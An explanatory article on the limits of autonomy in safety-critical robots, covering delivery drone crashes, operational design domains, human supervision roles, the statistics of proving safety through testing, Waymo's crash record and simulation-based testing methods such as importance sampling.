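# Limits of autonomy in safety-critical robots: unanticipated situations, hardware failure and human-robot partnership

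## What makes a robot safety-critical, and what does its autonomy consist of?

A safety-critical robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts physically, and whose failure can injure or kill someone. Examples include driverless taxis, delivery drones, surgical robots and the tracked robots that move through collapsed buildings. A chess program does not qualify because it does not act physically, and a robot vacuum cleaner barely does because the worst it usually does is scratch furniture. In a fenced factory cell, engineers control nearly everything a robot can encounter. Streets, airspace, hospitals and homes are open environments, where nobody can list in advance every object, event and behaviour a robot might encounter. Engineers and human-factors researchers (who study how people work with machines) have long debated how to prepare robots for situations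 nobody anticipated, and what part people should keep in the robots' work.

How dangerous a robot is depends largely on its weight, its height above the ground and where it operates. A delivery drone from the American company Matternet, with a maximum take-off weight of 13.2 kg, crashed about 50 metres from a kindergarten group. According to the Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board's *Final Report SUI-9903*, neither the children nor their two teachers heard a warning signal. Ignoring air resistance, an object falling from 60 metres hits the ground at more than 120 km/h. Over an empty test range, the same crash would have endangered only the drone.

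### One delivery, step by step

*Our commitment to a safer way to deliver*, from the Google offshoot Wing, describes a drone delivery. The drone climbs vertically to a cruising height of typically 150 feet (about 45 metres), follows a predetermined route at up to about 60 miles an hour, descends to hover at about 25 feet, lowers the package on a tether and flies back to its charging pad. The software controls the flight with a loop that roboticists call sense-plan-act, which it repeats many times a second. Estimating, a further step between sensing and planning, deserves separate treatment because a good deal goes wrong there.

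**Sensing** produces raw readings from cameras, satellite positioning and altitude sensors. Amazon's current delivery drone, the MK30, uses cameras to detect trampolines and clotheslines that may be missing from satellite images. A surprise occurs at this step when the sensors register something badly, such as thin wires, whose detection Amazon counts among the hardest problems of low flight. A fault occurs when a sensor stops working or gives wrong readings. Amazon paused its service in January 2025 over concerns about dust in the altitude sensors. It had discovered the problem only after flying in the Arizona desert, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*.

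**Estimating** uses the readings to work out the drone's own state and its surroundings, such as its height, its speed and whether the shape below is a dog. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) cites an anonymous source who said that the navigation system on an earlier Amazon model confirmed a landing if two of three sensors agreed. The software has to infer the landing because no sensor can detect it with certainty. Every later step relies on such estimates, so a drone with working motors and a sensible plan can still crash if its height estimate is wrong, as two MK30s did during a software test in December 2024.

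**Planning** chooses a path. Wing's software plans the route before take-off from the weather, known obstacles and airspace restrictions, and the drone does not proceed if its automated checks find something out of order, as Wing (2021) explained. Amazon builds a detailed model of the operating area and draws flight paths through it that avoid known obstacles. Much hangs on the word "known". In October 2025 two MK30s struck a crane in Tolleson, Arizona, which its crew had put up between 7:30 and 8:00 in the morning, after Amazon's ground staff had scanned the area at about 6:58. (The times come from NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025), a copy of the narrative by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator.)

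**Acting** is the work of the motors, propellers and winch. A motor can fail, and wind can push the drone off course. Scientific American reports that gusts were among the concerns of designers at Zipline, another delivery company, when they considered lowering packages on a tether. The loop can correct some of these errors. If a gust pushes the drone sideways, the next round of sensing detects the displacement and the next plan corrects it. The loop can't correct a bad altitude reading this way, because each new round starts from the same bad reading.

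The sense-plan-act model has been criticized. From the mid-1980s, the roboticists Rodney Brooks, Ronald Arkin and others built robots from modules that map sensor readings directly to actions, and many later designs added a layer of reasoning on top of such modules. The online text *Autonomy*, which covers this history, suggests that much of the criticism had more to do with the limits of early robots than with the model. The simple loop is good enough for finding where problems can arise.

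Both companies also add a system that monitors the loop. The MK30 carries a separate monitoring computer that can hand control to a backup controller and send the drone home. A Wing drone that cannot finish its delivery either returns or makes a slow, controlled landing, preferably among trees or in a field. Engineers call a stable end state, such as a drone landed in a field or a vehicle parked at the kerb, a minimal risk condition.

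### Autonomous at what, and where?

Bradshaw, Dignum and colleagues (2012) argue in *Human-Agent-Robot Teamwork* that autonomy results from an interaction between the system, the task and the situation, and that "autonomous system" is strictly speaking a misnomer. On this account, the drone is not autonomous in the way that it is light, even though people only load and supervise it on this trip. No machine or person can do every task in every situation unaided, but even the simplest machine can manage alone if somebody constrains the task and the setting tightly enough.

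*The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, a 2013 follow-up by Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, gives the example of a thermostat, which runs a house's heating for years without help until it drifts out of calibration or somebody installs it outdoors in Antarctica. Similarly, a Wing drone is autonomous at flying a planned route in ordinary weather, but it can't get itself out of a tree after a contingency landing there, so Wing sends people to fetch it.

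The 2013 article also divides autonomy into self-sufficiency, which is a machine's capability to take care of itself, and self-directedness, which is its freedom from outside control. A machine can have more of one than the other. NASA did not fully trust the early Mars rovers to act alone, so a large team of engineers managed them in detail, and the rovers had more self-sufficiency than their operators let them use. The opposite mismatch, in which a machine has more self-directedness than self-sufficiency, is the one that injures people.

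AI researchers have often defined autonomy more strictly. Zilberstein (2015) writes in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* that they usually call a system autonomous if it makes and carries out a plan without human intervention "even when it encounters unexpected events". Few working robots fully meet this definition. Zilberstein prefers to call them semi-autonomous, and gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck in a corner, needs to go upstairs, or diagnoses a sensor failure that only a technician can repair.

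Autonomy also has a practical measure, neglect tolerance, which is how long a person can leave a robot alone. This too varies with the setting. A Mars rover in trouble can enter a safe mode, keep its battery charged and wait for instructions from Earth. Zilberstein calls this a live state, one from which the robot can still reach its goal with human help, and contrasts it with a dead end, from which it cannot. A hovering drone has no comparable way to wait, because hovering drains its battery and it has to land within minutes.

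### The operational design domain

If a robot is autonomous only relative to a setting, somebody has to specify that setting. Engineers call it the operational design domain, meaning the conditions, such as roads, weather, speeds and places, in which the makers intend the robot to work. A fair part of the MK30's domain is public. The drone carries packages of up to five pounds, flies within about 7.5 miles of its base and no higher than 400 feet, and can fly in light rain.

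Such a statement gives testers something definite to test and operators a reason to keep the drone on the ground in a storm. But weather can change in mid-flight and put the drone outside its domain while it is still on its route. The drone then has to detect the change with sensors that the change itself may have degraded. The statement is also limited to the categories that its writers thought of. According to the record, the first MK30 flew into the crane in daylight, with calm wind and ten miles of visibility. It was at its planned height and, by all these measures, inside its domain. A new place can also bring new conditions, such as the dust in Arizona.

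Bradshaw and colleagues argue in their 2013 article that designers always work from assumptions about the task and its surroundings, and that software that performs very well within those assumptions may fail badly when the context changes. Even with a written boundary, therefore, the robot must detect when it has crossed it, and people may have to respond.

### The people, and the ladder of levels

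What those people can do depends on the role the designers have given them. A teleoperator steers the robot from a distance. An on-board supervisor rides in the machine while it drives itself, watches continuously and steps in without waiting for an alert. California required such a "test driver" in Google's early self-driving cars. A fallback driver may attend to other things but must take over when the machine signals, and needs enough warning to grasp what is happening on the road. A remote assistant gives advice, for example that it is all right to pass a stopped lorry, while the robot controls its own movements. A teammate shares the task with the robot throughout, as a surgeon might during an operation, and each adjusts to what the other is doing.

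Real job descriptions do not always fit one of these. According to the National Air and Space Museum, Wing's pilots watch over an area and make decisions about local weather and air traffic, and since 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, has allowed one pilot to oversee several delivery drones at once. The FAA's proposed rule for routine flights beyond the operator's sight, Part 108, includes an "operations supervisor" with overall responsibility and, where needed, "flight coordinators" who oversee the aircraft directly. Neither would need a pilot's certificate, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The final version was still under federal review at the start of December 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

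Researchers have usually described the division of work between person and machine with a scale. The most widely cited one, by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, has ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests a single action, at level 5 it carries out the action if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. At level 7 the computer acts first and then informs the person. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. Numbering the levels this way makes independence from people look like the goal.

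Critics have objected for years to ranking robots by levels of autonomy. In 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that the US military abandon the debate over how to define the levels. It reasoned that a mission consists of many functions that change as it goes on, and that a person and a computer can share each function differently. Bradshaw and colleagues quote this reasoning with approval. A single level could not describe a Wing drone flight, for example, because the software plans the route while a pilot judges the weather. When an emergency service's drone needs the same airspace, Wing gives way sometimes through software and sometimes through manual coordination.

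It is also doubtful that full autonomy belongs at the top of the scale. *Autonomy* suggests that peer-to-peer collaboration may be harder to achieve, because a robot that works with people as a peer must act alone when necessary and also coordinate with others. Bradshaw and colleagues would stop using levels of autonomy as a basis for design, but that may go too far. Sheridan's scale still specifies who approves what when it is applied to one function at a time, as some human-factors researchers recommend.

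### Three sources of trouble

A robot working alone can fail because it meets a situation that nobody imagined, because it meets one that its designers imagined but wrongly believed it could handle, or because a part breaks. The term "unanticipated situation" covers the first two cases. A broken part is a fault, which is a defect in a component that may or may not make the whole system fail.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Engineers guard against broken parts with redundancy, which means more than one way of performing a function, but a spare motor won't prevent a collision with a crane. Mishandled situations call for better software and more testing, since the designers know what to test. Sebastian Thrun, who led the early stages of Google's car project, gave two examples in 2012: the car can ignore a plastic bag blowing across the road but must obey a policeman signalling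 traffic to stop. Wires are another example. Amazon had worked on wire detection for years, but one of its MK30 drones still clipped an internet cable while leaving a garden in Waco, Texas, in November 2025. Engineers can't write tests for situations that nobody imagined, so a robot can only handle them with general competence, a safe way to stop, or help.

Actual cases are harder to classify than the definitions suggest. Amazon's staff scanned the rooftops twice a day because new obstacles appear, so they had anticipated obstacles like the Tolleson crane, though not the crane itself. The assumption that a morning scan would still be accurate at midday was wrong. The dust in Arizona is also hard to classify, since a sensor with no manufacturing defects can still give false readings in dusty air. After an accident, almost anything seems imaginable, so investigators will tend to find few events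 that nobody could have thought of.

### Will the need for people go away?

One side in the long-running dispute expects data and engineering to reduce all three sources of trouble until people are no longer needed. Amazon already claims that its drones can face "new, unexpected situations and still make safe decisions". Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, predicted in 2012 that self-driving cars would be available to everyone within five years. They were not, though driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in some cities. The missed date shows that the work was harder than Brin thought, but not that it can never be finished.

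The other side holds that the need for people is permanent and should shape the design from the start. Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018), in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, argue that automation creates new work for its operators, who must now monitor the machine. Bradshaw and colleagues support the case with two claims. The first, a forecast made in 2013, is that even the brightest machines will remain narrower than people in their reasoning and less sensitive to context "for the foreseeable future". Better machines can weaken this claim. The second is that people took part in the hardest deployments, among them the Mars rovers and disaster robots, because joint work with people was part of the mission itself, and not merely because the machines fell short. This claim would still apply to a more capable robot, because someone has to set the goals,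 coordinate with everyone else who uses the same streets or airspace, and take responsibility for the result.

An engineer on the other side can reply that a company may do all of this from an office, with nobody watching any particular flight. Much of the disagreement then depends on how often a robot needs a person's help as it improves. Operators can measure whether that rate keeps falling towards zero or levels off above it.

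## How much testing would show that a robot is safe?

If a robot needs a person's help every few hours, its operator can get a usable estimate of that rate within days. Deaths are so rare that a fleet may go for years without causing one, and this may only be because it has not driven very far. A short probability calculation shows how far a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate that it is safe.

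### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that a robot fails at a constant rate of r per mile and that each mile is independent of the others. It completes one mile without failing with probability 1 − r, and n miles with probability (1 − r)^n, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. A longer run without failure is stronger evidence that the rate is below r. Testers usually require a run long enough that a robot with rate r would complete it only one time in twenty. Setting e^(−rn) to 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, or about 3, so the robot needs to complete about 3/r miles without a failure. This is the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence. The 95% is the probability that the test would catch a robot that fails at rate r, not the probability that this particular robot is safe, which also depends on what else the testers know about it.

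In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died on the roads for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance robot cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers by that measure. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the American research institute RAND, calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, because robots no better than human drivers are more likely to cover a given distance with at most one death than with none. Injuries are much more frequent, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the same test for injuries would take only 3.9 million miles, or about two months for the same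 100 cars.

Most developers claim that their robots are safer than human drivers, and a modest improvement is much harder to show than parity. Suppose a robot causes 20% fewer deaths. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the robot about 43. A random count typically differs from its average by about the square root of that average, here between six and seven. For 95% confidence that the robot is safer, the gap has to be about 1.6 times that, or eleven deaths. The expected gap is also eleven, so 5 billion miles are barely enough. The robot will do worse than its average about half the time, and the test will then miss the improvement. Kalra and Paddock found that reducing this risk to one in five takes more than 11 billion miles. For a 5% improvement the figure is 215 billion, because each halving of the gap roughly quadruples the distance needed.

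Even these figures are optimistic, because they treat the death rate for human drivers as known and fixed, but it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. By the same arithmetic, though, testers can detect a very large improvement with far fewer miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish the safety of their cars by test-driving them before release, and that some uncertainty would remain whatever other methods they used. According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), releasing cars early rather than waiting might help them improve faster and save more lives overall, but a crash by a car that was not quite ready could provoke a backlash that stopped the industry.

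### When the software changes

The calculation also assumes that the robot stays the same throughout the run. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a message from Lorenzo Strigini, a specialist in software reliability, who considers the RAND inference correct provided that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Developers of driverless cars change both when they release new software and move into new cities.

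Miles driven before a software change count towards the new version's record only if there is separate evidence that the change did no harm. A stricter rule would start each new version again from zero miles, but that seems too harsh for a small correction, such as one to the way a car signals before pulling out. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it may be than the old one. The only direct way they saw to gain confidence in a repair was to run the software for a long time without trouble. The faster a conscientious developer corrects its robots, therefore, the less of its record describes the robots now on the road.

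### What aviation had already found

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft decades before driverless cars. A common requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini noted that, at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems. The US road death rate is about one death per 3.7 million hours, assuming a speed of 25 miles an hour, so the aviation target is a few hundred times stricter.

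Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, calculated how long it would take to test life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They assumed a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, or an average of 10 billion hours between failures. One copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years, and a single failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

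Developers repair software after each failure, and statisticians have models that predict the reliability of the repaired program from the lengthening intervals between failures. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In the first program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after one repair to less than 0.1% after six. Extending the trend to the aviation target, they found that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear. The corresponding times for the other five programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

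Littlewood and Strigini explained that testing has diminishing returns because testers first find the faults that cause failures most often. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it removes less risk. In one command-and-control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the average time then expected between failures, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Data on some large systems suggested that about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Removing such faults one at a time could be very expensive and barely change the failure rate, although together they might matter a good deal.

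As well as testing, Littlewood and Strigini examined redundancy and good engineering practice, and found that even all the evidence combined fell short of the most demanding requirements, often by several orders of magnitude. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they thought this was still broadly true, but rejected the common reading that they had set one numerical limit for all software. They added that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, so the doubt was now about whether the test set-up could be trusted rather than how long the test could run.

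Many robots do not need to meet an airliner's standard. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of robotic surgery, arguing that because surgeons fail fairly often, a moderately dependable robot might already reduce the risk to patients. A driverless car falls between the two. Testing it to the standard of human drivers is feasible for injuries but very expensive for deaths. Testing flight-control software to the aviation standard is not feasible.

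### Counting kinds of surprise

A failure rate combines all kinds of failure into one number. In an open environment, it also matters whether failures keep coming from the same few kinds of situation or from a new kind each time, because engineers can prepare for a few recurring kinds but may never be able to prepare for every new one.

Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed a way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind during their codebreaking work in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. If engineers have logged 1,000 surprises and 60 of them are the only one of their kind, an entry picked at random has a 60 in 1,000 chance of differing in kind from all the other 999. The next surprise on the road is in almost the same position relative to the log as that entry is to the other 999, so the chance that it will be of a new kind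 is about 6%.

If kind i makes up a share p_i of all surprises, the probability that it is still missing from the log after N surprises is (1 − p_i)^N. The expected share of surprises that belong to missing kinds is therefore the sum of p_i(1 − p_i)^N over all kinds. The expected number of kinds with exactly one entry is the sum of N p_i(1 − p_i)^(N−1), which, divided by N, almost exactly equals that expected share. The Good-Turing estimate of the share is therefore the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of surprises, and it requires no list of the missing kinds.

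The estimate depends on what somebody decides to count as a kind. A dog, a deer and an escaped horse might be three kinds or one, and an engineer who sorts more finely will get a higher estimate. The estimate is also valid only if future driving is similar to the driving in the log, which it won't be if a fleet moves from Phoenix to a city with snow. It covers only frequency, not severity, so the missing 6% might be harmless or might include the worst crash the fleet will ever have.

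### Light tails and heavy tails

With a light tail, a moderate number of kinds account for nearly all surprises, and the Good-Turing estimate soon falls close to zero as the log grows. Rare kinds are so numerous in a heavy tail that together they still make up a sizeable share of all surprises, even though each one is unlikely. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, illustrated the difference at a NASA workshop with two imaginary cars (*Software Risk and Autonomy*, 2018). Each car meets an unsafe surprise once in a million miles and drives a billion miles of tests. The table adds the Good-Turing estimate to his example, keeping his assumption that all the kinds are equally common.

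| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises during the test | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Average distance between surprises of one given kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Share of the kinds that occur during the test | practically all | about 1% |
| Good-Turing estimate for the next surprise | below 0.01% | about 99% |
| Distance between surprises after engineers fix every kind seen | very long, if all the fixes work | about 1.01 million miles |

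Before the repairs, the two cars have identical safety records. Afterwards, the first may be almost free of surprises, while the second has improved by 1% after a billion miles of driving and a thousand repairs. Koopman concludes in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that a simple process of driving, failing and fixing may never make a car like the second acceptably safe. It would have to handle new situations in general and detect when it had met one.

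The example is deliberately extreme, and Koopman himself put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide. The log with 60 single entries would lie between the two cases. Perfect repairs there would remove 94% of the surprises and increase the distance between them from one million miles to about 17 million. Collecting the next thousand surprises would then take about 17 times as much driving. Littlewood and Strigini found the same law of diminishing returns in software.

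The amount of testing needed depends heavily on how many kinds of surprise each repair fixes. Koopman's arithmetic assumes just one. But a car that learns to brake for any solid object in its lane can deal with sofas, ladders and fallen branches, even if it has never met them. Koopman accepts that generalizing from observed events to whole classes of unusual situations will help. If developers can do this well, 100,000 kinds of surprise may need only a few hundred repairs.

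Koopman's more recent essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, gives two reasons to doubt this. The first is that many surprises are new combinations of familiar things. A car that stops at a stop sign on a fixed post may go once the way is clear, but if a road worker is holding the sign, the car must wait until the worker turns it round. The sign, the pole and the person are all familiar, so a category such as "unusual objects" will not include this case. The second reason is that retraining sometimes fails to correct the behaviour that prompted it. Koopman speculates that the cause is the use of a single learned system that runs from sensors to steering. He thinks that catching enough edge cases (rare or unusual situations) to leave an acceptable risk is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all.

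### Waymo's record

The strongest evidence for autonomy comes from Waymo, a driverless-taxi company. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Compared with human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, Waymo's cars had 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. These figures include every crash in which a Waymo car made contact with something while travelling, no matter who was at fault.

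Waymo's fleet is also adding miles much faster than Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars could. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million miles to the end of March, so the cars added about 50 million in three months. The hundred cars would drive about 22 million in a year. However, Waymo collected these miles after release, most of them with paying passengers on board and other road users nearby. It describes the crash record as a check on its earlier safety decisions, not as the basis for them.

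The comparison with human drivers depends on a benchmark that is hard to construct. Waymo's researchers start with police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where the company operates, leaving out freeways. They then weight the human crash rate towards the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. They count crashed vehicles per mile instead of crashes per mile. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles per mile with human crashes per mile would make the robots look nearly twice as dangerous as they are.

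One adjustment favours Waymo. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo's researchers raise the human injury rate to 3.77 per million miles, against 0.67 for Waymo. Without this correction, the fall would still be about three-quarters, instead of 82%. The figure for serious crashes includes no such correction, but it rests on very few events. A fall of 95%, or 55 crashes, means that Waymo's cars had about three where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, a standard calculation puts the true fall between roughly 85% and 99%.

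The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and speeding drivers. That is reasonable for estimating how a city's injuries would change if robots replaced the present mix of drivers, but attentive, sober drivers would be a higher standard. Waymo says it cannot make that comparison from crash rates because nobody knows how many miles such people drive. The benchmark does not adjust for the time of day either, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

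Outside checks of Waymo's safety record exist, but they are only partly independent. *Traffic Injury Prevention* published a peer-reviewed analysis by Waymo's researchers of the first 56.7 million miles. It found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, and the figure has barely changed since, although the distance has grown almost fivefold. The reinsurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo, analyzed insurance claims instead. Over 25 million miles, it found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than among human drivers in general and 90% fewer than among drivers of recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference. Waymo publishes the crash identifiers and mileage that others need to repeat its calculations, but the crash reports also come from Waymo, under a reporting order from NHTSA, which can investigate inconsistencies.

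Waymo says that it has driven too few miles for a statistical comparison of deaths, and it counts them together with serious injuries. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271 million miles, so even a record without any deaths would fall just short of the 95% standard, and one death would leave it much further short. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, which makes it the wrong benchmark for city taxis. If the cars reduced deaths by only 20%, showing that improvement would take 11 billion miles, or about half a century at the fleet's recent pace.

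Waymo's record is further limited because it combines all software versions. Separating them would leave too few miles for each, though recent versions account for most of the total. The record also comes from cars that can call on remote human assistants and that drive on what Quartz (2026) describes as pre-mapped urban roads.

A heavy tail does not change the measured average crash rate, because the crash counts already include every surprise the cars met, of known or unknown kinds. Waymo similarly argues that its cars could not have such low crash rates if they were unable to handle most of the challenges that people meet in a lifetime of driving. But a heavy tail does imply that further improvement will be slow, that a new city may bring new surprises, and that the worst events may not have happened yet. Koopman compares this last point to a lottery: someone who examined a million tickets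 would probably find no top prize and could wrongly infer that there was none.

### A good average with a bad spot

A fleet can have an excellent average and still fail repeatedly in one type of situation, because the average weights each situation by its share of the miles driven. Suppose one mile in 10,000 involves a situation where a robot crashes 100 times as often as people do on an average mile, while everywhere else it crashes 82% less often than people. That situation adds one percentage point to its crash rate relative to people's, so the overall improvement is 81% instead of 82%, a difference nobody would notice in the published figures.

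Waymo's own breakdown shows that the benefit varies by type of crash. Its fleet had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than expected (15 rather than 404), but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes (88 rather than 169). Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of the fleet's remaining injury crashes. The count does not separate cases in which a human driver hit a Waymo car from behind, so it does not prove that the software is weak here.

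Crash statistics miss some repeated failures. A car that illegally passes a stopped school bus exposes children to a serious risk each time, but this counts as a crash only if the car hits something. Tech Brew (2026) points out that Waymo's trouble with school buses isn't an edge case in the usual sense, because school buses are common. Every car with the same software is also likely to make the same mistake, whereas a person who misunderstands the rule is only one driver.

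Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, treats a net reduction in harm as only the starting point. He and the law professor William Widen would also require that the cars do not shift risk onto vulnerable people or drive in ways that would count as negligent in a person. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), they observe that industry standards concentrate on hazards that somebody has already identified, which is not enough in an open world.

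Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a critic who makes a related objection, that a drug company cannot excuse deaths in a trial by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway. The analogy is good on one point, since a favourable average does not excuse a company from investigating each death. It is weaker as an argument against comparing self-driving cars with human drivers, because regulators approve drugs with dangerous side effects when the benefits are large enough. On the evidence so far, Waymo's cars prevent many injuries on the streets where they operate, which is a strong reason not to keep them off those streets until every weakness is fixed.

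More driving is also a slow way to find the remaining situations that a car handles badly. If a situation takes up one mile in 10,000, it accounts for only about 27,000 of 271 million miles. By the zero-failure bound, driving those 27,000 miles without a crash would rule out only crash rates higher than about one per 9,000 miles, while human drivers in Waymo's cities have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles. A developer who needs a tighter bound has to stage the situation on a closed course or in a simulator.

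## What can simulation find, and what does it miss?

In a simulator, engineers can stage a dangerous situation thousands of times without hurting anyone, and repeat it after every change to the software. The simulator connects the robot's own software to a virtual world. Many times a second, it calculates what the robot's sensors would register, the robot's software chooses an action, and the simulator moves the virtual robot and everything around it accordingly.

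### One simulated test, step by step

*Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) reviews 247 papers on robot testing and illustrates them with an imaginary robot that carries food in a restaurant. The robot has to reach the right table without hitting anyone or exceeding 0.8 metres per second.

Engineers first model the walls, tables and chairs in a simulator such as Gazebo and give the virtual robot the same sensors as the real one. If something has already gone wrong in a real restaurant, they can rebuild the scene from the robot's logs instead.

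In scenario-based testing, engineers next set the scenario's parameters. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) distinguish three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as "a customer steps into the robot's path". A logical scenario gives ranges, for instance that the customer appears between half a metre and three metres ahead. A concrete scenario gives every parameter a single value, which the simulator needs to run.

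When the software runs, the restaurant robot starts in the kitchen and receives the coordinates of Table 3, and the simulator logs its position, speed and progress. A program then scores the log. The robot passes if it hit nothing, kept below the speed limit, stopped within 0.3 metres of the table and reported that it had finished. If it fails, the engineers correct the software and rerun the earlier tests to check that the correction broke nothing else. They can then change the parameters to look for a worse case.

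Scoring a simulated test is hard because its designers have to anticipate the right behaviour as well as the scene. Testers call the rule that separates a pass from a fail an oracle. According to slides from LAAS, a French research laboratory, it often detects only catastrophic events such as collisions. A robot that gives up because chairs block the aisle has failed its mission but may have behaved correctly. It is more dangerous to pass a robot that behaved wrongly. Koopman's road worker with a stop sign is easy to simulate, but a test that checks only for collisions would pass a car that drove off before the worker turned the sign round, as long as it hit nothing.

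### Looking for worse cases

The most direct way to get a realistic scene is to replay a real event. After the ExoMars lander crashed in October 2016, at a cost of about $350 million, investigators recreated the circumstances in simulation and the virtual lander crashed too. In *Crashing simulated planes is cheap*, Timperley, Afzal and colleagues use this crash to argue for testing in simulation earlier. The investigators, however, took the circumstances they simulated from the real crash.

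Replay also can't show how other drivers would react to new software. If the software brakes earlier than the car in the log did, the driver behind would have braked too, but the recorded movements stay the same. Engineers must therefore replace the recording of that driver with a model of how drivers react.

Testers can go beyond recorded events by varying the parameters at random, but the number of possible scenes grows very quickly. Ten parameters with ten possible values each give 10 billion combinations. Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests by requiring only that every pair of values from different parameters occur together at least once. Any two parameters have 100 combinations of values, and each test covers one of them, so a complete set needs at least 100 tests. Such a set may miss a failure that needs three particular values at once.

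Search-based testing uses the result of each run to choose the next. Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, applied it to ANYmal, a four-legged inspection robot from the Swiss company ANYbotics. They started from five hand-made scenes, such as narrow corridors and cluttered spaces. A program moved, resized and rotated the obstacles, ran the robot's navigation software in each new version, and then further altered the versions in which the robot came closest to an obstacle. The same tool can start from a real drone flight by adjusting virtual obstacles until the simulated flight resembles the logged one.

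One experimental navigation algorithm completed 40.3% of the missions that the search had generated for it. A newer algorithm completed 71.2% of the same missions. Neither figure predicts how often ANYmal would fail in a factory, because the search picked the missions for their difficulty, and some of the failures were safety stops or timeouts, not collisions. The comparison may also overstate the newer algorithm's advantage, because the search had targeted the older one's weaknesses. Khatiri and colleagues therefore generated a second set of tests for the newer algorithm. ANYbotics later used the tool for six months on five of its own algorithms. Its engineers reported that the tool found weaknesses their manual tests had missed, but the company kept the performance figures confidential.

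### Making rare crashes frequent

A search can find a dangerous scene without showing how often the robot would meet it. To estimate that, testers need to know how probable different scenes are, but if they sample scenes at their natural frequency, almost every run will be uneventful. Importance sampling avoids this problem by sampling dangerous scenes far more often than they naturally occur, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling.

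Suppose a pedestrian steps out late in one of every 10,000 encounters, and a car hits the pedestrian in 5% of those cases and never otherwise. The true collision rate is 0.0001 × 0.05, or 5 per million encounters. A million ordinary runs would produce only about five collisions, too few to estimate the rate well.

If the pedestrian instead steps out late in half of 10,000 runs, the 5,000 late cases produce about 250 collisions. Late cases are 5,000 times as common in this test as in the world, so each collision receives a weight equal to the natural probability of a late step divided by its probability in the test, which is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The weighted total is 250 × 0.0002 = 0.05, and dividing by 10,000 runs gives 5 per million again. The typical error is about 6%, and ordinary sampling would need some 50 million runs to match it.

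In general, if a scene x has probability p(x) in the world and q(x) in the test, a collision in that scene counts as p(x)/q(x) of a collision. Developers have to get p(x) from real traffic because the simulator can't supply it. If pedestrians actually step out late once in 1,000 encounters, the estimate above is ten times too low, and more runs won't reveal the error.

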